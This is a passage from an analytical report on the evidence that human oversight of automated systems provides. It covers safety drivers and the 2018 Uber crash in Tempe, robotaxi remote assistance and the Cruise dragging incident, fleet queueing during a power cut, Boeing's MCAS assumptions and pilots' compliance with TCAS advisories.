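A safety driver may supervise the same car on the same route for months, whereas most experiments are short and the participants know that researchers are studying them. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues note that people may feel less at risk in a simulator and so have less reason to respond quickly. Drowsiness and the length of the automated drive probably also affect takeover times, but Zhang and colleagues could not analyse them because many studies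 did not report them.

Another problem is that 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. A safety driver in the third uneventful week of a trial probably isn't expecting an emergency, unlike a participant who has just had one.

A developer could measure *m* more directly with surprise drills, by planting errors on a closed course at unpredictable points in a normal shift. The 3 / *r* rule for failure-free driving also applies here, so the developer would need about 300 drills without a miss to show with 95% confidence that drivers miss fewer than 1% of errors. This takes a large team, because each driver can be surprised only once or twice. The drills would also have to cover the last hours of a shift as well as the first. The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

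Cameras that record where the driver is looking are cheaper and cover every shift. They can show how often the driver would be looking away when an error occurred, but they would not identify people like the 21 drivers on the test track.

### When errors become rare

Koopman and Osyk argue that a system that fails less often can be harder for a supervisor to keep safe, because human performance varies nonlinearly with the failure rate. The NTSB cites research that similarly found people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. It calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency."

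The following numbers are invented to show how this could affect a test programme. The last column is *e* × *m*.

| Stage | Distance between dangerous errors | Errors per million miles | Share missed | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 miles | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Middle | 2,000 miles | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Late | 100,000 miles | 10 | 50% | 5 |

From the early to the middle stage, the car makes dangerous errors one-twentieth as often, but the collision rate doubles. At an average of 25 mph, an early-stage driver faces a dangerous error every four hours. A middle-stage driver faces one every 80 hours, or about two working weeks. A late-stage driver faces one every 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and catches only half of them.

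The middle-stage driver still catches 96% of the errors, but the trial may need extra protection, such as shorter shifts, a second person or automatic emergency braking.

The developer might not notice the change. In a 100,000-mile trial, the expected number of collisions rises from one to two, a difference that random variation could easily obscure. Takeovers also become much less frequent, which looks like an improvement in a dossier.

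How far this happens in practice depends on how quickly attention declines, which the invented miss rates do not measure. If drivers in the middle stage missed only 1% of errors instead of 4%, the collision rate would be 5 per million miles, half the early rate. In general, the trial gets safer if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. A developer should therefore estimate *m* again after each major improvement, because an early estimate would be too optimistic if Koopman and Osyk are right.

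### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe with one operator on board. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The table combines the car's data with video of the operator, both from the NTSB report. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

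| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
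| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering ends automated driving | Starts to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It discarded her previous positions each time it changed the classification, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

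Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms and unnecessary hard braking. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would slow down gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In an emergency like this one, the design depended almost entirely on the operator noticing the danger unaided.

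The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during an earlier loop. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

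The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving a curve, when it was about 243 feet from the point of impact. That limit seems cautious, because a car covers less ground as it slows. From 44 mph, at the braking rate police measured there, the car would have stopped in about 70 feet, leaving the operator about 2.7 seconds to react. In the meta-analysis, the average takeover time in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds. An operator who was watching the road and reacted in that time would have stopped before reaching Herzberg, although most of the people in that average were helped by an alert.

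### What Uber's records showed beforehand

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the same operator that automated driving was about to end. She took control three seconds later, close to the average in the meta-analysis. This would have counted as a success in a takeover log. Her response showed that she could react to an alert, but the system's design also required her to spot dangers without one.

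The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no reprimands, and had received a performance reward in late 2017. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode across its test fleet, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. In one, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, so the takeover caused a collision but may have prevented a worse one.

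The inward-facing cameras recorded the most useful evidence about *m*, but Uber rarely looked at it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, video reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept no record of checks that found nothing, so nobody could tell what share of the checked operators had broken the rules. Most checks followed a report about a possible violation, and nobody had reported the operator in the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her video before the crash.

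### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to make notes about events. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made the change less than five months before the crash, and that other companies such as Cruise used two people.

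If two people each miss one error in ten and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same error only one time in a hundred. Uber's pairs probably offered less protection, because the second person was often looking at a laptop and both sat through the same uneventful hours. Still, a colleague in the next seat might have warned the driver or discouraged the driver from watching television. The NTSB concluded that the change to a single operator removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

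The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

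The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The crash is consistent with Koopman and Osyk's argument, but one case cannot show how much the car's reliability contributed to it. The show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, so her attention did not simply fade during this trip. She may have learned from many uneventful trips that she could get away with watching, or she may have been willing to break the rule from the start. In either case, Uber could have discovered the problem by reviewing the video of her.

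### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The driver now only monitored the road and took over if necessary, while the other person made the notes and acted as a second observer. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

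Uber also shortened the shifts. Before the crash, operators could drive for up to ten hours, with a break required only after four and a half hours of continuous driving. The new limit was four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

These measures address the failures in Tempe fairly directly. The chime would probably have interrupted the operator's longer looks at her phone. It would not help a driver who watches the road and wrongly expects the car to react, as the 21 drivers on the test track did. The NTSB described the second operator and the monitoring as a beginning.

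Other changes made the car less dependent on the driver. Uber worked with Volvo to keep the car's built-in emergency braking active during automated driving. It removed the one-second delay from its own system and let that system brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

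Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo's system. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, also recreated the conditions on a closed course, using a standard car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before impact. This is good evidence that leaving the Volvo system on would have helped.

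In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. This is weaker evidence of general improvement, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

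At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Afterwards, Uber set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. In November 2018, it sent the federal road safety regulator a voluntary report on its safety plan, and it later published a safety case framework. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish introducing a full safety management system, which the company expected to do by 2024.

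## Remote assistance and on-site rescue records

A driverless car has no safety driver, but staff in an operations centre respond to its requests for help, and a field crew collects it if it cannot continue. In the shuttle's safety case, records of this help belong mostly under sub-claim 3, which covers trips that the vehicle cannot finish alone. Unlike a safety driver's takeovers, this help usually starts with a request from the vehicle, so the records leave out any danger that the vehicle did not recognise.

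### How a vehicle asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The replies, from Aurora (2026) and six others, describe roughly the same steps:

1. Trigger. The vehicle reaches a situation that its software is unsure about, such as an unusual road closure. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), its trucks often start moving towards a minimal risk condition at the same time.
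2. Question. The vehicle sends a view of the scene, sometimes with a plan. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and ask an agent to approve what they propose.
3. Answer. The agent approves the plan, answers a question or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Waymo says this takes a matter of seconds on average, counted from the request.
4. Check. The vehicle compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo gives the example of a car that put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
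5. Fallback. If no answer comes, the vehicle makes itself safe. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. If Motional's agents cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send a field crew.

Waymo's cars sometimes request remote assistance even when they could confidently proceed without it, and they resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. A request that the car resolves by itself is not an intervention, because no person changed the car's behavior.

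All seven companies say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions this, citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. One case does not show how often this happens, but it suggests when a vehicle is least able to reject bad advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but if it cannot tell whether a bus is loading children and asks a remote agent, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

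### Advice, remote driving and physical recovery

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a distant person takes over the steering, braking and speed. Six of the seven companies say their staff do not drive remotely. Tesla, the seventh, allows it as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. In February 2026 the company said it had never used this tool outside training.

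A delay in the connection matters much less for remote assistance than for remote driving. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the difference as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels more than four feet in that time, so the delay is a serious concern for Tesla, which gave the senator's office no latency figures. In remote assistance, the agent needs seconds to study the scene and answer, and the vehicle has to check that nothing has changed during those seconds anyway.

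Physical recovery means someone goes to the vehicle and repairs it, tows it or drives it away. A vehicle waiting for a crew may block a lane much longer than one waiting for remote advice, so a dossier should give separate counts for the two kinds of help.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The driverless car hit her and stopped. Cruise says the car misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

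*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition when it dragged the pedestrian. A companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The argument is convincing, but the rule would probably have to cover every collision, because this car had lost track of the pedestrian. Waymo's cars, by contrast, alert an agent after a collision but are designed to pull over with or without confirmation, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars can detect when pulling over would hurt someone.

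The fullest account of what Cruise knew is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the regulator of passenger services. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* overstates the report's evidence when it concludes that remote staff seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one remote operator saw the pedestrian land on the car and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel never managed to interview either operator. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash, from a director who had looked at data from the remote assistance centre.

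More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed officials later that day. In the meetings with the mayor's office, the DMV and the federal road safety regulator, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the woman being dragged, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's early communications with some regulators said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise did discuss the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless vehicles.

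Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. However, its clients were Cruise and GM, it did not interview the regulators, and it could not be certain which video the DMV saw. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. An approver who receives only a company's summary of an incident is in much the same position as the DMV was, and should also ask for the vehicle's logs and the remote staff's records.

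The suspension also drew attention to how much help Cruise's cars received. In November 2023, after a press report that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote online that the cars had remote assistance 2–4% of the time. The company later said that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo. Vogt explained that the cars often opened a session before it was certain they needed help, and that many sessions ended before a person looked (Newsio, *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles*, 2023).

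If the vehicles averaged 10 mph, Cruise's figures imply a session roughly every half hour, lasting between half a minute and just over a minute. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. Each assistant would then have had between 0.3 and 0.8 open sessions on average, with little spare capacity for a surge in requests at the upper end of that range.

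### What the published figures count

In late 2024, over 80% of truck developer Aurora's commercial loads between Dallas and Houston needed no on-site support, according to its *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*. Aurora expected this share to be about 90% when it launched driverless trucks, and never to reach 100%, because of problems like burst tyres. The trucks still carried operators at the time, so the 80% figure presumably depends on Aurora's judgement of which loads would have needed someone on site.

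PlusAI (2025), another truck developer, reported that 76% of its trips in the first half of 2025 were free of remote assistance, up from 69% in the previous six months. Trips on which an onboard safety driver intervened also don't count as assistance-free. The company was aiming for more than 90% at its commercial launch, planned for 2027. The table applies the definitions to four events.

| Event | Aurora: trip free of on-site support? | PlusAI: trip free of assistance? | Cruise: counts as a session? |
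|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle asks for help but resolves the problem itself | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A remote agent suggests a path | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| A safety driver takes over briefly | Depends on whether the load needed it | No | No |
| A crew replaces a tyre | No | Unclear | Not necessarily |

A truck could therefore need remote advice on every trip and still score 100% on Aurora's measure.

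The share of unassisted trips also depends on trip length. If interventions happen at random, with an average of *k* per trip, the share of trips without any is exp(−*k*). PlusAI's 76% then corresponds to 0.27 interventions per trip and the 90% target to 0.11, so reaching the target means removing about 60% of interventions. A rate of 0.27 per trip would be one intervention every 730 miles on a 200-mile route, but one every 73 miles on a 20-mile route. PlusAI measures a specified route, so its figures are comparable over time if the route stays the same. It also reported that its trucks drove 98% of their miles without intervention. This figure is higher than 76% because a short intervention takes up few miles but makes the whole trip count as assisted.

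Robotaxi companies have been less open since Cruise's disclosure. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff intervene. May Mobility said the figures are not standardised and could mislead. Waymo said the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them alone. Waymo's objection is a good reason not to publish the number of requests by itself, but the senator had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. Answering that question would have avoided the problem.

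Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week. These figures give a rough upper limit on how often agents help. Seventy agents provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, or 10.6 seconds per mile. If each request takes 30 seconds, agents could answer at most one every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, since agents are not busy all the time, but the staffing figures alone cannot rule out a rate like Cruise's.

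Waymo also reports that the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre, observed training and daily operations, and checked that agents were assisting the vehicles and not driving them remotely. According to Waymo, they confirmed that the programme follows the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. As process evidence, the audit makes Waymo's description of its procedures more credible, but it does not show how quickly agents would answer if requests suddenly multiplied.

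### Which claims the records support

A developer needs response times, especially the slowest ones in the busiest hours, to show that staffing is adequate. An average can hide these slow responses, as it can hide slow takeovers.

Records of immobilised vehicles help show whether stops are safe, but a count alone is hard to interpret. A vehicle may be right to stop when its software is uncertain, so a low count could mean either that the vehicle is capable or that it keeps driving when it should stop. A stop in an empty car park also counts the same as one that blocks a fire engine. The developer should therefore record where each vehicle stopped, for how long, what it blocked and whether anything hit it. The record should continue until the vehicle is somewhere safe, because, as the Cruise crash showed, a car can do further harm after its first stop.

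A fall in requests per mile, which Waymo reports, supports the claim that vehicles depend less on people. To make this convincing, the developer must show that it did not simply raise the threshold at which vehicles request help. Changes in the mix of requests are weaker evidence. At Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This suggests that engineers largely fixed one weakness, but it does not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

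None of these records shows that a vehicle drives safely between requests. Cruise's car pulled forward because its software had misread the collision, and a confident error does not trigger a request for help. An approver still needs the evidence under sub-claim 1, such as collision records and replays. It would also help to check whether vehicles had requested help before their collisions and near-misses, because if they rarely had, requests are a poor indicator of dangerous situations.

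### When every vehicle asks at once

Prompt responses on ordinary days show that there are enough agents when vehicles request help independently. There can quickly be too few when a shared cause leads many vehicles to request help at once.

Suppose 800 robotaxis share 20 agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Together the agents can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks once every 40 minutes, so the fleet makes 20 requests a minute. The agents are busy half the time, and under standard queueing assumptions fewer than 1% of requests have to wait for a free agent.

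Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each moving car asks once every 10 minutes. Requests jump to 80 a minute, twice what the agents can answer, and every car waits where it is until it gets an answer. Let *W* be the number of cars waiting. Since only moving cars make new requests, *W* grows each minute by about

(800 − *W*) / 10 − 40

The growth stops when *W* reaches 400.

| Minutes after the power cut | Cars waiting | Minutes to get an answer |
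|---|---|---|
| 5 | 157 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 253 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 346 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 380 | 9.5 |
| Eventually | 400 | 10 |

Half the fleet ends up stopped, although no car has broken down and every agent is working at full speed. The company would need about twice as many agents to keep up, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. The first lights went out at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers took longer.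 Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

During those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to move the car by hand in at most 63 cases, and Waymo knows of two in which first responders did so.

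The sudden change after hours of normal service fits what we would expect from the queueing example once requests exceed what the agents can answer. But the 1,593 stops do not directly measure the queue. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that only a manual review could show whether a car had needed help. The CPUC also asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone took corrective action, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer, so outsiders cannot compare the waits with those in the table.

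The example also leaves out how stationary cars affect each other. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate problem.

Companies generally say that a vehicle will pull over if it loses its connection. In San Francisco the problem was slow responses from remote assistance, and some cars waited for them at junctions instead of pulling over. A safety case that covers only a lost connection would have missed this. The developer also has to decide how long a vehicle may wait in a given place and what it should do when that time runs out.

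Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars will now cross junctions with dark lights "more decisively", and describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment.

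These changes should shorten the queue, but they also remove some of the human checks. Safety at dark junctions will depend more on the car's own driving, so it becomes a question for sub-claim 1 rather than sub-claim 3. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. The crossings made without an agent's confirmation are the most useful for assessing sub-claim 1, but Waymo has not said how many there were.

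## Pilot override in aviation approvals

Aircraft manufacturers have relied on people to catch machine failures for much longer than car developers have, and aviation rules specify when a manufacturer may count on the pilot. The manufacturer usually has to predict how pilots will respond to a failure that has never happened in service. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a prediction of this kind proved wrong. Pilots' responses to collision warnings are easier to check because radar stations and flight recorders capture them.

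### How a system safety assessment works

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which the regulator issues once the maker shows that the design meets a long list of rules. One US rule covers failures of equipment and systems. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one accepted way to comply with it.

Engineers first ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or malfunctioned. Each harmful result is a failure condition, and its severity determines how often it is allowed to occur.

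| Class | Typical effect | Effect on the crew | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possible injuries | Much more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | Too overloaded to be relied on | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | 10⁻⁹ |

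The engineers then show that the design stays within these limits. They can use a fault tree, for example, which starts from a failure condition and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines, and a design that meets them may still need other evidence.

### Credit for the pilot's response

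The pilot's ability to correct a fault affects this assessment mainly through the severity class. Engineers may class a fault that pushes the nose down as major if the pilot can easily correct it, even though the aircraft could crash if nobody did. Relying on the pilot can therefore raise the permitted failure rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, a factor of 10,000.

As with safety drivers, let *m* be the share of these failures that the pilot does not correct. If the fault occurs at the limit for a major condition, the crash rate is 10⁻⁵ × *m*. A pilot who corrects 99 out of 100 failures reduces it to 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the catastrophic limit. To meet that limit, *m* must be at most one in 10,000. By the 3 / *r* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 surprise tests without a miss.

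The FAA does not ask for a value of *m*, because it considers the probability of crew errors infeasible to quantify at present. The maker should instead verify that the aircraft gives the necessary indication, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists judge this together, and in complex cases they may need simulator or flight tests. If they consider the indication recognisable and the workload not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew corrects the problem.

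In effect, this sets *m* to zero. An invented error rate might be no better, but an approver should know which severity classes depend on this assumption and how far each would rise without it.

### How this differs from a safety case

In certification, the regulator has already decided that an aircraft that meets the rules is safe enough. The manufacturer has to show compliance, but much of the reasoning that connects compliance to safety is in the rules and guidance. Anyone making a safety case has to write that reasoning down and defend it.

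Certification makes it easier to treat manufacturers consistently, and the rules are based on long experience of accidents. But people who apply an assumption from official guidance have little reason to look for defeaters. The system safety assessment is also narrower than a safety case for a whole operation. For instance, the rule does not cover an aircraft's inherent behaviour in a stall, which falls under other rules.

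Aviation uses explicit safety arguments where standard design rules cover less of the risk. Under EU Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that changes its system must present a complete, documented argument that the change meets its safety criteria and will continue to do so. Drone operators also write safety cases, because the risk of a flight depends heavily on where it takes place.

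### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

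A high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric trim motor.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately trim away the extra force. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they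 were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls become heavier and saw the nose drop. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor or any other cause of the movement. A faulty sensor would also have triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in service faced these warnings along with the stabiliser movement, so their problem was less clear than the one in the simulator.

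### What the pilots did

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then used the cutout switches | Crashed, killing 157 |

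A log of interventions on Lion Air 610 would have contained a long run of successes before the crash. Most of the pilots' trim inputs countered the stabiliser movement, as Boeing had expected of their first response, but the pilots did not go on to use the runaway stabiliser procedure when the movement recurred. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, whereas MCAS paused after each of their inputs, which may have made the pattern harder to recognise.

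The previous crew's success showed that pilots could control the failure, but also that the aircraft had a dangerous fault. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer after landing about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light. The most useful information for the next crew would have been that the stabiliser had moved by itself and that the cutout switches had stopped it.

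After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the switches, but a correct diagnosis was not enough, because they still had to recover an aircraft that was already trimmed nose-down. They had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more.

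### What certification practice changed

NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. Its report used the preliminary accident reports and focused on the assessment process, so it does not give a full account of what caused the crashes. Its seven recommendations asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure;
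- require the same of other airliner makers;
- notify foreign regulators;
- develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses;
- build those methods into its rules and guidance;
- set design standards for tools that show pilots which action matters most;
- require such tools on airliners.

In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA's 2024 circular implements this and replaces guidance from 1988. Manufacturers should now check indications across different causes, flight phases and operating conditions. This would make it harder to defend a simulator test that left out the faulty sensor. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew responds badly or not at all, and change the design or the task if the crew may not act in time.

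This is a substantial improvement on paper, but the circular is voluntary guidance and still lets the manufacturer assume the pilot will succeed once specialists have judged the response achievable. Boeing also made the aircraft less dependent on the pilot by redesigning MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and activate only once for each high angle-of-attack event.

### How often pilots follow collision warnings

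The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of other aircraft and, when a collision seems likely, issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or level off. In most aircraft the pilot must fly the manoeuvre by hand. According to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide from the airline trade association IATA and Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about fivefold, and the pilot's response is the most important single factor in how well TCAS performs.

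Pilots are expected to start the manoeuvre within five seconds of a first advisory, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, compared this standard with twelve months of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit each advisory to radar stations, so the data include advisories that pilots ignored, which a log of takeovers would omit. The researchers could grade pilots' responses to 1,032 of the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

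The responses were graded in two ways. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed, within a small margin. The lenient method allows for reaction time and the limit on acceleration.

| Response | Strict, after 8 s | Strict, after 12 s | Lenient, after 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| Too weak or none | 24% | 17% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% |
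| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% |

The strict method can be too harsh at eight seconds. If an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute receives an advisory to descend at the same rate, a pilot who reacts after the permitted five seconds needs about another six seconds to reach that rate. The method would penalize this pilot for responding as expected. The 12-second results include only advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds.

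The "opposite" category is even more misleading. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of airline pilots and air traffic controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA) reported that 34% of advisories led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. "Opposite" was the study's own label, but few of these pilots had manoeuvred the wrong way. Most had been climbing or descending fast and levelled off late, so after eight seconds they were still moving in their original direction. By the lenient method, about 90% had at least begun to change their vertical speed in the right direction.

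Even by the lenient method, pilots fully followed only about a third of advisories to climb or descend, compared with more than 60% of those to level off. In one case where the pilot did not adequately follow a climb advisory, the two aircraft passed within 24 feet of each other vertically and a nautical mile horizontally.

On average, aircraft passed further apart when pilots followed climb and descend advisories, but the researchers had only five such cases for this comparison. They also did not estimate how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS, which they would need to know to measure its benefit.

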